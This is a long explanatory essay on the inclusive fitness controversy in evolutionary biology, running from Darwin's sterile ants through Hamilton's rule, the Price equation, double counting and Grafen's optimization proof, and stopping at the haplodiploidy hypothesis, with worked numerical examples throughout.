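# The inclusive fitness controversy and what organisms are designed to maximize

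## Fitness, relatedness and the two questions in dispute

Inclusive fitness is a measure of reproductive success that counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own reproduction. Biologists use it to explain why some organisms help others even when this reduces their own reproduction. The standard case is the worker ant, which in many species is sterile and spends its life rearing the queen's young. Natural selection builds up a trait because individuals with a slightly better version of it leave more offspring, which inherit the improvement, but a sterile worker has no offspring to inherit its traits. Darwin (1859) recognized this problem before inclusive fitness theory existed, writing in *The Origin of Species* that the neuter insects had at first seemed to him a difficulty "insuperable, and actually fatal to my whole theory".

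Darwin found the distinctive features of sterile worker ants harder to explain than their sterility. He saw no great obstacle to selection producing members that worked and never bred, if the colony did better with them. But workers also have no wings, some have no eyes, and their instincts differ from those of both parents. In some species they form distinct castes, with soldiers and ordinary workers in the same nest. Darwin had to explain how such features could accumulate step by step when the animals that have them leave no offspring. He answered that selection can act on the family. A cattle breeder who likes the meat of a slaughtered animal breeds from the same stock to get more like it. In the same way, fertile ants that tended to produce useful workers left more fertile descendants with the same tendency.

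Darwin had no theory of genes and could not work out how large the benefit or how close the kinship had to be. William Hamilton did so in 1964. His condition, now known as Hamilton's rule, is that a gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c the cost to the helper and r their relatedness. Biologists have argued ever since about how widely the rule applies and what follows from it. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, found no consensus nine years after a critical article in *Nature* had reopened the dispute. In November 2026 Wild and West, in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, were still defending Hamilton's concept against a proposal to replace it in textbooks.

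Writers on artificial intelligence came to the subject by arguing that evolution "trained" humans on inclusive genetic fitness, somewhat as engineers train a model on an objective, but that humans ended up wanting other things. This analogy depends on what, if anything, selection leads organisms to maximize, and biologists disagree about that.

### Alleles, selection and personal fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences some trait, and it can exist in several variants, called alleles. Most animals are diploid, which means they carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. They pass one of the two at random to each offspring. The frequency of an allele is its share of all copies of the gene in the population. A hundred diploid animals carry 200 copies of a gene, so if 40 of those copies are one allele, its frequency is 0.2.

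Selection changes that frequency when carriers and non-carriers reproduce at different rates. The arithmetic is easiest for organisms that have a single copy of each gene and reproduce by cloning. Suppose that four of ten such organisms carry allele A and leave three surviving offspring each, while the other six carry allele B and leave two each. The next generation has twelve of each kind, so the frequency of A rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, give the general rule that the change in frequency, multiplied by average fitness, equals the covariance between carrying the allele and the number of surviving offspring. In the example, 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24, which is the covariance. The calculation is the same whether the carriers of A did better because they were better at finding food or because they had more helpful neighbours.

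An individual's personal fitness is the number of its offspring that survive to adulthood, so a sterile worker's personal fitness is zero. When biologists speak of a gene "for" helping, they mean only an allele that makes its carrier more likely to help, to some degree and in some conditions.

### Altruism and eusociality

Biologists define altruism by its effects, not its motives. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, define it as behaviour that is costly to the actor and beneficial to the recipient, with both cost and benefit measured over a whole lifetime. A young bird that helps at another pair's nest, later inherits the nest and raises more chicks over its lifetime than it otherwise would have is therefore not altruistic in this sense, whatever it gave up in its first season. West and colleagues call behaviour mutual benefit if it benefits both parties, selfishness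 if it benefits the actor at the recipient's expense, and spite if it harms both.

Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, gives bad-tasting insects as an example of altruism, because a predator that eats one learns to avoid others of the species. Sterile workers are the extreme case, and they live in societies that biologists call eusocial. In *The evolution of eusociality*, Kreider and Pen trace the usual definition to work on bees in the 1960s. It requires that group members care for the brood together, that generations overlap, and that some members give up some or all of their reproduction in favour of others. Ants, termites and honeybees qualify, as do naked mole-rats on most accounts. Some biologists would extend the term to any society in which reproduction is unevenly shared, and others would restrict it to species with permanent castes, so a claim about how "eusociality"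 evolved can depend on which species its author has in mind.

Why altruism should survive at all is easiest to see as a problem in a small model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* imagines a large population of organisms that meet in pairs, reproduce by cloning and either help their partner or do not. The number of offspring an organism leaves depends on what both of them do:

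| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Organism helps | 11 | 0 |
| Organism does not help | 20 | 5 |

If pairs form at random, helpers and non-helpers are equally likely to meet a helper. Non-helpers do better with either kind of partner, leaving 20 offspring against a helper's 11 when paired with a helper, and 5 against 0 when paired with a non-helper. When half the population helps, helpers average 5.5 offspring and non-helpers 12.5. The non-helping type therefore spreads until no helpers remain. Everyone then leaves 5 offspring, although each would have left 11 if all had helped.

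Helping can spread only if helpers meet other helpers more often than they would by chance. Kinship is the most common way this happens.

### Relatedness

Relatedness measures how much more likely a social partner is to carry the actor's genes than a random member of the population is. In ordinary diploid species, one can calculate it by tracing a single gene copy through the family tree, if the parents are unrelated to each other.

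Each gene copy in an animal's body came from one of its parents, say the mother. She gives one of her two copies of the gene at random to each offspring, so a full sibling received the same copy with probability 1/2. Half-siblings have only one parent in common. The copy came from that parent with probability 1/2, and the parent also passed it to the half-sibling with probability 1/2, so the probability that both have it is 1/4. For first cousins, the copy must have come from the parent through whom the two are related, that parent's brother or sister must carry it too, and he or she must have passed it on. Each step has probability 1/2, so the product is 1/8. Hamilton's own list, which Wild and West quote, includes the same three values, with one for clones and zero for neighbours whose kinship is negligible.

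The comparison with a random member of the population is needed because strangers can also share an allele that is common. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 0.2 and an animal has two copies of it. Each copy of that gene in its full sibling has a 1/2 chance of descending from the same parental copy as one of the animal's own, and otherwise it is effectively a random draw from the population. The chance that it is the allele in question is therefore 1/2 + (1/2 × 0.2) = 0.6, compared with 0.2 for a stranger and 1 for the animal itself. The sibling exceeds the population average by 0.4 and the animal exceeds it by 0.8, so the ratio is again 1/2. Sharing an allele that nearly everyone carries gives an animal no special genetic interest in its siblings.

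Relatedness works differently in ants, bees and wasps. Their females develop from fertilized eggs and their males from unfertilized ones, so a male has only one copy of each gene and gives all his daughters the same set. Full sisters share everything they got from their father and, on average, half of what they got from their mother, so their relatedness is 3/4. A female's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, since they have no father. The figure of 3/4 is not enough to explain why worker ants raise sisters instead of daughters, to whom they would be related by 1/2. As Kreider and Pen explain, when a colony raises equal numbers of both sexes, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is also 1/2, the average of 3/4 and 1/4.

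### Additivity and weak selection

Two assumptions come up at almost every stage of the controversy. The first is additivity, which means that the fitness effects of different individuals' actions add together. If helping leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and the partner with 3 more, then under additivity two organisms that help each other each have 2 more offspring than if neither had helped.

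The payoffs in the table are not additive. When only one partner helps, it leaves 0 offspring instead of 5, a loss of 5, and the other leaves 20 instead of 5, a gain of 15. If these effects were additive, two helpers would each leave 5 − 5 + 15 = 15 offspring, but they each leave 11. The difference, d = −4, is called synergy, an effect that arises only when both partners help.

Synergy makes it harder to say whether a gene will spread. Suppose that each organism in the table has a probability of 1/2 of meeting a copy of itself and otherwise meets a random member of the population, which corresponds to a relatedness of 1/2. When helpers are very rare, they average 5.5 offspring and non-helpers average 5, so helpers increase. When nearly everyone helps, helpers average 11 and non-helpers average 12.5, so helpers decline. The population stabilizes when a quarter of its members help. If the effects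 were additive, the difference between the two types would be the same at every frequency, and a single comparison of costs with benefits would show whether helping spreads.

Non-additive effects are probably common in nature. Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, gives the example of alarm calls. An animal that calls reveals its position to the predator, so it gains less from the calls of others than a silent animal would. The benefit of a call therefore depends partly on whether the listener has also been calling.

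The second assumption, weak selection, often makes that complication negligible. It holds that the gene variants being compared differ only slightly in their effects on fitness. Birch uses a version in which one variant makes its carrier call with probability q and the other with probability q + δ, where δ is very small. Suppose a call gives a listener 3 extra offspring, or only 1 if the listener has also called. With δ = 0.01, the additional calling gives 0.03 extra offspring to a listener with the old variant and 0.0298 to one with the new. The interaction depends on both small differences, so it shrinks with the square of δ, and the effects are additive to within one per cent. If one variant always called and the other never did, the same interaction would cut the benefit from 3 to 1. Whether weak selection is a reasonable assumption therefore depends on how large the steps were in the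 evolution of social behaviour.

### Two questions

The dispute over inclusive fitness concerns two questions. The first is when a gene for a social behaviour spreads through a population, which biologists can check by counting copies of the gene from one generation to the next. The second is what quantity, if any, the resulting organisms look designed to maximize. An eye looks designed for seeing because selection has kept one small improvement after another, and biologists would like to know whether a single standard likewise determines what counts as an improvement in social behaviour. West and colleagues call such a quantity the maximand and distinguish it from the process of selection that produces it.

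An answer to the first question can leave the second open. If the organisms in the table meet only clones of themselves, helpers always meet helpers and leave 11 offspring each, while non-helpers leave 5, so the helping gene spreads. Personal fitness, averaged over each type, is enough to show this. But a helper does not appear designed to maximize its personal fitness, since it would leave 20 offspring instead of 11 if it stopped helping while its partner continued. Its behaviour does maximize the total for the pair, which is 22 when both help, 20 when only one does and 10 when neither does. So the quantity that predicts the spread of the gene is not the one the organism appears designed to maximize.

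Birch explains why predicting changes in gene frequency and judging improvement can require different measures. A predictive measure may be a property of an allele or of a whole class of organisms, such as the growth rate of all organisms with a given genotype. A standard for improvement has to be a property of the individual organism, and it has to remain correct over a long series of mutations, while the population and its surroundings change. It can be less exact, because it need only indicate the direction of selection, not its speed. Birch therefore agrees with the critics that inclusive fitness is a limited tool for prediction, but defends it as a standard for improvement.

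Biologists disagree widely on the first question. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* quotes one camp as writing that the rule "almost never holds" and another as calling inclusive fitness "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". Even if the second camp is entirely right, it does not follow that organisms maximize inclusive fitness, which is why Birch and Okasha insist on keeping the two claims separate. For instance, gene frequencies can cycle indefinitely. A biologist could then calculate every step of the change correctly even though the population never settled on a behaviour that was best by any measure.

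## 1964 to 1970: Hamilton's rule and the definition of inclusive fitness

The geneticist R. A. Fisher came close to Hamilton's rule in 1930, while discussing bad-tasting insects, whose deaths teach predators to avoid others like them. Where larvae live in groups, these are often the victim's siblings. Fisher reasoned that protecting a sibling counts half as much in selection as protecting the insect itself, but that the protection covers the whole brood, which may be large. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, thought this was probably the earliest precise statement of any case of his principle.

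J. B. S. Haldane, another founder of mathematical genetics, approached the problem twice. In 1932 he imagined a population divided into tribes that grow faster the more altruists they contain. A gene for altruism could then increase in number for a while, if it started common enough in a small tribe. Hamilton objected that altruists still become a smaller share of every tribe, so their number must eventually fall too, unless the tribes break up from time to time and altruists happen to gather again in some of them. In 1955 Haldane asked whether a trait that made people risk their lives for a drowning child could evolve, and answered that it depended on kinship. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, judged the argument essentially the same as his own, though not entirely explicit and apparently restricted to rare genes. In a better-known story, Haldane said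 he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, but Birch and Okasha report only that he "is said to have quipped" this.

Neither Fisher nor Haldane had a general rule for relatives of every degree, or a measure of fitness to go with it.

### The papers of 1963 and 1964

Hamilton studied altruism as a doctoral student in London and was dissatisfied with biologists who explained social behaviour by the good of the species. Gardner (2015), in *Hamilton's Rule*, recounts how a summary of Hamilton's results was published before the full paper. Hamilton wrote the long paper first, but a reviewer, who turned out to be the biologist John Maynard Smith, asked him to split it in two. During the delay, Hamilton sent a short summary to *Nature*, which rejected it at once, and then to *The American Naturalist*, which published it in 1963.

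In a summary of just over two pages, Hamilton imagined an allele G that causes some kind of altruism and an alternative, g, that does nothing. G spreads if the genes that the behaviour adds to the population's gene pool include G at a higher frequency than the pool as a whole. Helping a random member of the population cannot achieve this, because such a member carries G, on average, at the population's frequency. Helping a relative can, if the relative gains enough to make up for the chance that it lacks the gene. If the relative gains k times what the altruist loses, the condition is k > 1/r. Since k is the benefit b divided by the cost c, this is the same as rb > c. An animal acting on this principle would give its life to save more than two brothers, but not for fewer. E. L. Charnov introduced the name "Hamilton's rule" in 1977.

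Hamilton (1964) published the full model a year later, in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*. The model considers organisms that breed once, at the end of a fixed period. Each starts with the same basic unit of reproduction, which its own genotype and its neighbours' behaviour can each increase or decrease. Hamilton called this total "neighbour-modulated fitness". It is the individual's actual reproduction, but it is awkward to calculate for each genotype because one has to know how likely each kind of neighbour is.

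He therefore credited every effect to the individual that caused it. When an animal helps a relative, a fraction r of the benefit goes to copies of its own genes, shared by descent. The remaining 1 − r goes to other genes, which are in effect a random sample of the population's. Hamilton added up the shared part over everyone the animal affects, including itself, and called the sum its inclusive fitness effect. He called the rest the diluting effect. Dilution multiplies all alleles in their existing proportions, so it can slow a change in gene frequency but not reverse it. A gene that benefits its carriers' siblings therefore spreads at half the speed of one that gives the carriers the same advantage.

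The same reasoning limits selfishness. An animal should take food or space from a full sibling only if it gains at least half of what the sibling loses. Hamilton also expected altruism to be most common in species whose members stay near their birthplace, even if they cannot tell kin from strangers, because their neighbours are usually kin.

In the second paper Hamilton looked for evidence. An animal that has finished breeding has no future reproduction to lose, so even slight kinship with its neighbours should govern its behaviour. A camouflaged moth that lives on gives predators practice in spotting its kind, while a moth with warning colours teaches them to keep away. The zoologist David Blest had just found that camouflaged moths died sooner after breeding than moths with warning colours, as Hamilton's theory predicted. Hamilton also cited herring gulls, which accept strange chicks in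 the first days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, as chicks begin to wander between nests. The gulls are weaker evidence, because the older theory already explained why animals care for their own offspring. Hamilton conceded that some observations went against him, such as emperor penguins' eagerness to foster after losing a chick. He also proposed that the unusual relatedness of sisters in ants, bees and wasps had helped them become eusocial, but admitted that some evidence went against this too.

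### Stripping and augmenting

The best-known passage of the first paper defines inclusive fitness in words. Hamilton starts with the number of adult offspring an individual actually produces, which is then "first stripped and then augmented in a certain way". He removes whatever is due to the individual's social environment, leaving the number it would have produced without its neighbours' help or harm. He then adds the individual's own effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by its relatedness to that neighbour, with harm counted as negative.

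Suppose that a bird raises five young, two of which survive only because its sister helped to feed them. The bird in turn guards its sister's nest, so that she raises three more young than she otherwise would. It also takes food from a half-brother, who raises one fewer. Its personal fitness is 5, and its inclusive fitness works out as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
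| Young actually raised | 5 | 5 |
| Strip the young due to the sister's help | − 2 | 3 |
| Add the sister's extra young, at r = 1/2 | + 1/2 × 3 | 4.5 |
| Subtract the half-brother's loss, at r = 1/4 | − 1/4 × 1 | 4.25 |

The cost of guarding does not need to be subtracted separately. The bird would have raised more than three young unaided if it had not spent time at its sister's nest, so the 3 already reflects the loss. The two young stripped from the bird's total count towards its sister's inclusive fitness instead, as a benefit she provided, because crediting them to both birds would count them twice.

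Hamilton wrote of removing "all components" of an individual's fitness due to the social environment, which would seem to leave nothing for a termite queen that depends on her workers. Wild and West read the instruction more narrowly, as removing only the effects peculiar to an individual's own surroundings and keeping the effects of the average social conditions that every member of the population experiences. The two readings give the same result if the population consists almost entirely of non-helpers, as in many models of altruism, because the average member receives no help.

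### Price's equation

Hamilton's first derivation depended on the details of his model. George Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970) made a much shorter derivation possible. It gives a formula for the effect of selection on gene frequency that assumes nothing about how genes act or how organisms mate.

In its general form, the Price equation describes the change in the average of any characteristic z between one generation and the next. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose that individuals of a certain type make up a share q of the population and have fitness w, while the population's average fitness is w̄. Their descendants then make up a share q × w/w̄ of the next generation. If the parents have the value z and their descendants on average z + Δz, the new population average is the sum of q(w/w̄)(z + Δz) over all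 types. The old average was the sum of qz. Subtracting the old average from the new one and multiplying by w̄ gives

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The left side is average fitness times the change in the average of z. The first term on the right is the covariance of fitness and z, which is positive if individuals with higher z tend to leave more offspring. The second is the average difference in z between parents and their offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness.

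For gene frequencies, the second term usually disappears. Let z be the fraction of an individual's copies of a gene that are a particular allele, which is 0, 1/2 or 1 in a diploid animal. If parents pass on their two copies with equal probability, their offspring receive the allele in the same proportion on average, and Δz is zero apart from chance. This leaves the covariance rule from the earlier example of cloning organisms. Price noted that the formula also covers selection that has nothing to do with genes. For example, if students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ, and the course doesn't change their IQ, the formula gives the difference in average IQ between those who enrol and those who pass.

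The equation is general because it only describes how a population changes from one generation to the next. Frank calls it a mathematical tautology. Given full information about one generation and its offspring, it must be correct, but it does not provide the covariance for the following generation. Predicting evolution over more generations requires added assumptions about what determines fitness.

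### Deriving the rule

Hamilton's rule follows once one assumes that the effects of helping simply add up. Consider organisms that meet in pairs and have a single copy of each gene. Let g be 1 for an organism with the helping allele and 0 for one without, and let g′ be the same for its partner. Each organism has a baseline of w₀ offspring, loses c if it helps and gains b if its partner helps:

w = w₀ − cg + bg′.

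By Price's equation, the helping allele spreads if fitness has a positive covariance with g. The baseline is the same for everyone and contributes nothing. The covariance of g with itself is its variance, so

Cov(w, g) = −c Var(g) + b Cov(g′, g).

The variance is positive as long as both alleles are present, and dividing by it does not affect the sign. The allele therefore spreads if

b × Cov(g′, g)/Var(g) > c.

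The fraction is a regression coefficient, the slope of the straight line that best predicts the partner's gene from the organism's own. Defining relatedness, r, as this slope gives the condition rb > c.

Suppose the baseline is 5 offspring, helping costs the helper 1 and gives the partner 3, and a fifth of the population helps. Each organism meets a copy of itself with probability 1/2 and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A helper's partner therefore helps with probability 0.6 and a non-helper's with probability 0.1, so the slope is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Since 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1, helping should spread. Helpers average 5 − 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 offspring and non-helpers average 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.3, so the share of helpers rises from 20 to about 21.5 per cent in one generation.

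### Negative relatedness and spite

In 1964 Hamilton measured relatedness by descent from common ancestors, though he already knew that the relevant quantity was a regression. In his 1963 note he had used that word and treated the family-tree value as a close approximation when selection is slow. In 1970 he rederived his theory from Price's equation and defined relatedness as the regression. As Frank explains, the statistical association between the actor's genes and the recipient's is what counts. Common ancestry is the usual cause of such an association, but an association with any other cause has the same effect on selection.

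Relatedness can be negative when it is defined as a regression slope rather than a probability of shared descent. It is negative when recipients are less likely than the average member of the population to carry the actor's allele. Hamilton had concluded in 1964 that selection would always eliminate behaviour that harms both parties, but he and Price now saw independently that such behaviour, known as spite, could evolve.

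Suppose that half the population carries an allele for attacking others, and that only 40 per cent of the victims carry it. The allele's frequency is then 0.5 in the population, 1 in attackers and 0.4 in victims, so the relatedness of attackers to victims is (0.4 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.2. If an attack leaves the attacker with 1 fewer offspring and the victim with 10 fewer, then c = 1 and b = −10, so rb = 2, which is greater than c. The allele spreads, although both attacker and victim have fewer offspring, because the attacks remove more copies of the alternative allele than of the allele for attacking.

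Clear cases of spite in nature are hard to find. Frank discusses *Medea*, an allele in flour beetles. When a mother has one copy, her offspring that lack it die. If surviving carriers take the place of the dead, the allele gains extra copies and the behaviour is selfish. If nothing replaces the dead, *Medea* becomes more frequent only because there are fewer copies of the alternative allele, which Frank counts as spite. The review *Spite* lists several other behaviours, including one in western gulls, that biologists had described as spiteful but that probably bring the actor a direct reproductive benefit.

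### The actor's and the recipient's accounts

The derivation from Price's equation used neighbour-modulated fitness. It counted the offspring each organism had, including those it owed to its partner's help. Inclusive fitness credits those offspring to the partner. In the example of the pairs, with a fifth of the population helping, the two methods give these averages:

| | Helper | Non-helper | Difference |
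|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-modulated fitness | 5 − 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 | 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Inclusive fitness | 5 − 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The difference between the types is rb − c under both measures. Both neighbour-modulated figures are 0.3 higher because they include the help that organisms receive through random encounters. Helpers and non-helpers receive this help equally, so it does not affect which type gains. This help is Hamilton's diluting effect, and including it in average fitness makes the predicted speeds of change match as well.

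Birch and Okasha describe the two methods as different views of the same process. On the recipient's view, altruists do well because they tend to have altruistic neighbours, and on the actor's view, because they reproduce indirectly through relatives. The choice between them is largely a matter of convenience as long as the effects on fitness add up. But the actor's method is hard to apply when two partners raise an extra chick that neither could have raised alone, because there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

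### What Hamilton claimed about maximization

Hamilton also wanted to know what organisms shaped by such selection would appear designed to do. Marshall (2016), in *What is inclusive fitness theory, and what is it for?*, treats this question as a separate aim of the 1964 work and considers Hamilton's reasoning about it less formal than his derivation of the rule.

Geneticists had already shown that selection increases average fitness when individuals do not affect one another. Hamilton extended their proof to show that a population's average inclusive fitness increases from one generation to the next until it reaches a local peak, a point from which small changes in gene frequency can only lower it. With the numbers used above, average inclusive fitness is 5.1 when a fifth of the population helps and 5.5 when everyone does. When everyone helps, each organism has 7 offspring, so average inclusive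 fitness is not the same as average family size.

Hamilton's proof assumes that generations do not overlap, that mating is random, and that the behaviour depends on a single gene, which may have any number of alleles. Each act has a fixed effect, whatever the recipient's genotype or condition, and the effects add up. Selection is slow enough for relatedness calculated from family trees to remain nearly accurate. The proof also assumes that the animals' effects on their neighbours are beneficial. Where they do harm, Hamilton could show only that each generation changes in a direction that increases average inclusive fitness, and that the change might overshoot the maximum and leave the average lower than before. He also excluded new mutations, because the relatives of the first carrier may not have them.

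Hamilton nevertheless concluded that in a species that fits the model, "each organism appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The second paper restates this as a principle about behaviour, which he called "unrigorous". Under this principle, in each kind of social situation, an individual will seem to value its neighbours' fitness against its own in proportion to their relatedness.

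*Hamilton's missing link* (2007) objects that nothing in the 1964 work connects the result about the average with the claim about individuals. The connection is easy to supply when effects are additive. In the example, an organism that starts helping raises its inclusive fitness by −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, whatever its partner does and however common helping is. The behaviour that raises the average therefore also gives each individual the highest inclusive fitness. As with the paired clones described earlier, it does not give each individual the highest personal fitness. If the effects are not additive, the value of helping can depend on what others do, and the argument no longer works in this simple form. Hamilton thought that his principle would apply well beyond the model, but advised against complete confidence until there was a more comprehensive mathematical argument with a wider definition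 of inclusive fitness.

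## 1975 to 2009: maximizing organisms and Wilson's change of mind

Edward O. Wilson, a Harvard entomologist, explained Hamilton's theory to a wide readership in his textbook *Sociobiology* (1975). In the glossary, he defined inclusive fitness as an individual's own fitness plus its influence on the fitness of relatives other than direct descendants. Unlike Hamilton, Wilson did not remove the effects of others from the individual's own fitness, so the same offspring could count towards two animals' totals.

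### Counting offspring twice

*Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* (Levin, Caro and colleagues, 2019) traces the correction to Alan Grafen, an Oxford biologist who warned in 1982 against counting offspring more than once. The mistake can reverse a prediction. Suppose a rare allele makes its carriers help a full sibling, which reduces the helper's offspring by c = 2 and increases the sibling's by b = 3. Non-carriers hardly ever receive help, because the allele is rare. A carrier's sibling has a 1/2 chance of also being a carrier, so a carrier gains 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 offspring on average from being helped.

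| | Without stripping | With stripping |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of helping | − 2 | − 2 |
| Help received from the sibling | + 1.5 | left out |
| Help given to the sibling, at r = 1/2 | + 1.5 | + 1.5 |
| Effect on inclusive fitness | b − c = 1 | b/2 − c = −0.5 |

Carriers lose 2 offspring by helping and gain 1.5 by being helped, so they have 0.5 fewer than non-carriers. The allele therefore declines, as the correct sum predicts. The faulty sum wrongly predicts that helping will spread.

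Another version of the mistake is to credit an animal with all its relatives' offspring, including those they would have had without its help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* defines inclusive fitness this way, as an individual's reproductive output plus that of its kin, weighted by relatedness. On this definition, an animal's inclusive fitness rises whenever its sister breeds, even if the two have never met.

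Levin and colleagues found a similar error in a dispute about begging chicks. A comparison of 60 bird species had shown that chicks signal their needs less honestly when their parents are likely to die or to change partners between breeding seasons. The proposed reason was that later young would then be only half-siblings. Critics objected that a chick whose parents both find new partners gets two families of half-siblings instead of one family of full siblings, which should make no difference because 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. But a chick's restraint does not double the resources its parents have left. If it begs less, each parent saves an amount worth B to its later young. Those young receive 2B in total either way, which is worth B to the chick if they are full siblings but only B/2 if they are half-siblings. The chick's restraint does not produce the other young in the two new families, so they do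 not affect how much it should beg.

Some biologists still define inclusive fitness without stripping out the effects of the social environment. Szala and Shackelford (2019) count all of an individual's own offspring "regardless of who rears" them, and other biologists have since defended an unstripped measure as an improvement on Hamilton's.

### The animal as a maximizing agent

Stripping also matters for how biologists explain behaviour. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour suits an animal's circumstances, commonly treat the animal as an agent trying to maximize its inclusive fitness. They work out which available behaviour would achieve this and compare it with what the animal does. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* justifies using inclusive fitness here on the grounds that an individual causes, and so in principle controls, all the effects that the measure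 includes. For example, the measure counts the effect of a bird guarding its sister's chicks, but leaves out the effect of the sister feeding the bird's own chicks, because the bird doesn't control what its sister does.

*Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen 2006) illustrates how biologists expect animals to behave with the example of an animal that can either eat or hide. Hiding gives a payoff of 0.9. Eating gives 1.05, but if a predator is near, the animal has a 0.2 chance of being eaten, which reduces the average payoff to 0.84. Eating is therefore better unless the chance that a predator is near exceeds about 71 per cent. Suppose this chance is 80 per cent when the reeds rustle loudly and 20 per cent when they rustle quietly. The best strategy is then to hide when the rustling is loud and eat when it is quiet. An animal that does this need not calculate anything, but it behaves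 as if it knew the probabilities and revised them correctly on hearing the reeds.

Grafen wanted to prove that selection leads individuals to behave in ways that maximize their inclusive fitness. In his view, Hamilton had essentially shown that genes correlated with inclusive fitness increase, but had not made explicit how this leads individuals to maximize it. Earlier derivations of Hamilton's rule usually dealt with one social behaviour at a time. Grafen allowed each individual any number of behaviours, affecting any number of recipients, because he wanted to explain the design of the whole organism.

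Grafen's proof has two parts. In the first, he began with the Price equation and the number of offspring each individual actually has, then regrouped the fitness effects by actor, as Hamilton had. The regrouping leaves a remainder, which disappears if relatedness correctly measures the genetic similarity between actors and recipients, leaving the covariance between genes and inclusive fitness. In the second part, he wrote the animal's problem as an optimization program, a formal statement of the strategies available to the animal and the quantity it should maximize.

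He then proved four links between selection and optimal strategies. First, if every individual uses the best available strategy, selection does not change gene frequencies on average, and no mutant with another available strategy would spread. Second, if all individuals do equally well but a better strategy is available, gene frequencies still don't change on average, but a mutant with the better strategy would spread. Third, if individuals differ in inclusive fitness, selection can change gene frequencies, and the expected change in an allele's frequency equals its covariance with inclusive fitness relative to the population average. The fourth link is the converse of the first. If selection does not change gene frequencies on average and no available mutant would spread, every individual is using an optimal strategy.

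These links concern what an individual could gain by behaving differently, and so address the gap that critics had found in Hamilton's 1964 argument.

### What the proof assumes

Grafen assumed that fitness effects add up, although he wrote that this "is not in general a realistic assumption". He also excluded frequency dependence, in which the value of a behaviour depends on how common it is. The proof therefore does not cover cases like the opening table of payoffs. Grafen justified assuming additivity by arguing that biologists can often treat small effects as approximately additive, and that this approximation is useful only if inclusive fitness is maximized in the additive case.

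He also assumed that an act's effect depends only on the actor, so that recipients cannot differ in how well they use help. Finally, he assumed that all individuals face the same problems once good and bad luck average out. Grafen gave an example of how social life can violate this last condition. A female wasp can either raise two daughters or help her sister raise four instead of two. Measured in offspring, her loss is 2 and her gain is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5, so she should not help. But suppose that each group of daughters goes on to build a nest together, and that a group of four succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a group of two only 10 per cent. Measured in successful nests, her loss is 0.1 and her gain is 3/4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.375, so she should help. The results differ because the sister's third and fourth daughters add more to the chance of a successful nest than her first two do.

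A single organism may also contain genes with different maximands. Most of a woman's genes have a relatedness of 1/2 to her siblings, but those on her X chromosomes have a relatedness of 3/4 to her sister and 1/4 to her brother. Grafen expected the organism to look designed according to the relatedness that most of its genes share, because complex organs take many genes to build. He applied the same argument to "green-beard" genes, which Hamilton had imagined and Dawkins later named. Such a gene would give its carriers a visible marker, such as a green beard, and make them help anyone else who had it. Two unrelated carriers would have a relatedness of 1 at that gene and about zero at nearly all others, so selection would be unlikely to build elaborate adaptations for helping them. Common ancestry is much more important in practice than green-beard genes because it raises relatedness across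 most of the genome.

### Do the links show that organisms are near an optimum?

Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, accept Grafen's results but deny that they justify behavioural ecologists' usual assumption that selection, left to itself, will produce well-designed organisms. Selection will do so only if a wide range of variants is available, and Grafen's proof does not specify how wide the range is. If an insect's development permits only two wing shapes, both of them poor, the better one counts as optimal.

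Genetics can also prevent the best variant from taking over. Suppose that animals with one copy of each of two alleles leave 10 offspring, and animals with two copies of the same allele leave 8. Selection never removes the inferior combinations, because the fittest animals do not breed true. If mating is random, the population settles with both alleles at a frequency of 1/2, and half of each new generation inherits an inferior combination. Grafen's links still hold, but only because he counts hypothetical alleles when deciding whether there is scope for selection. An allele found only in the fitter animals would become more common, so there is scope for selection even if no such allele exists.

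Grafen regarded these cases as exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte reply that interactions between genes are common, so one cannot assume that the exceptions are rare. The success of research that treats animals as maximizers may show that the exceptions are usually rare, but then the assumption is justified by that success rather than by the mathematical links. This objection seems right. Grafen showed what an optimum would mean in terms of gene frequencies, but how close real organisms come to one is an empirical question. Later theorists tested the maximization claim in the non-additive cases that his proof left out.

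### The haplodiploidy hypothesis

Hamilton's explanation of why ants, bees and wasps so often became eusocial fared differently from his general theory. These insects make up most of the order Hymenoptera, whose system of sex determination is called haplodiploidy. His explanation, the haplodiploidy hypothesis, is that a female gains more by raising sisters (relatedness 3/4) than by raising her own offspring (relatedness 1/2). This seemed to explain both why eusociality evolved so often in the Hymenoptera and why the workers are always female.

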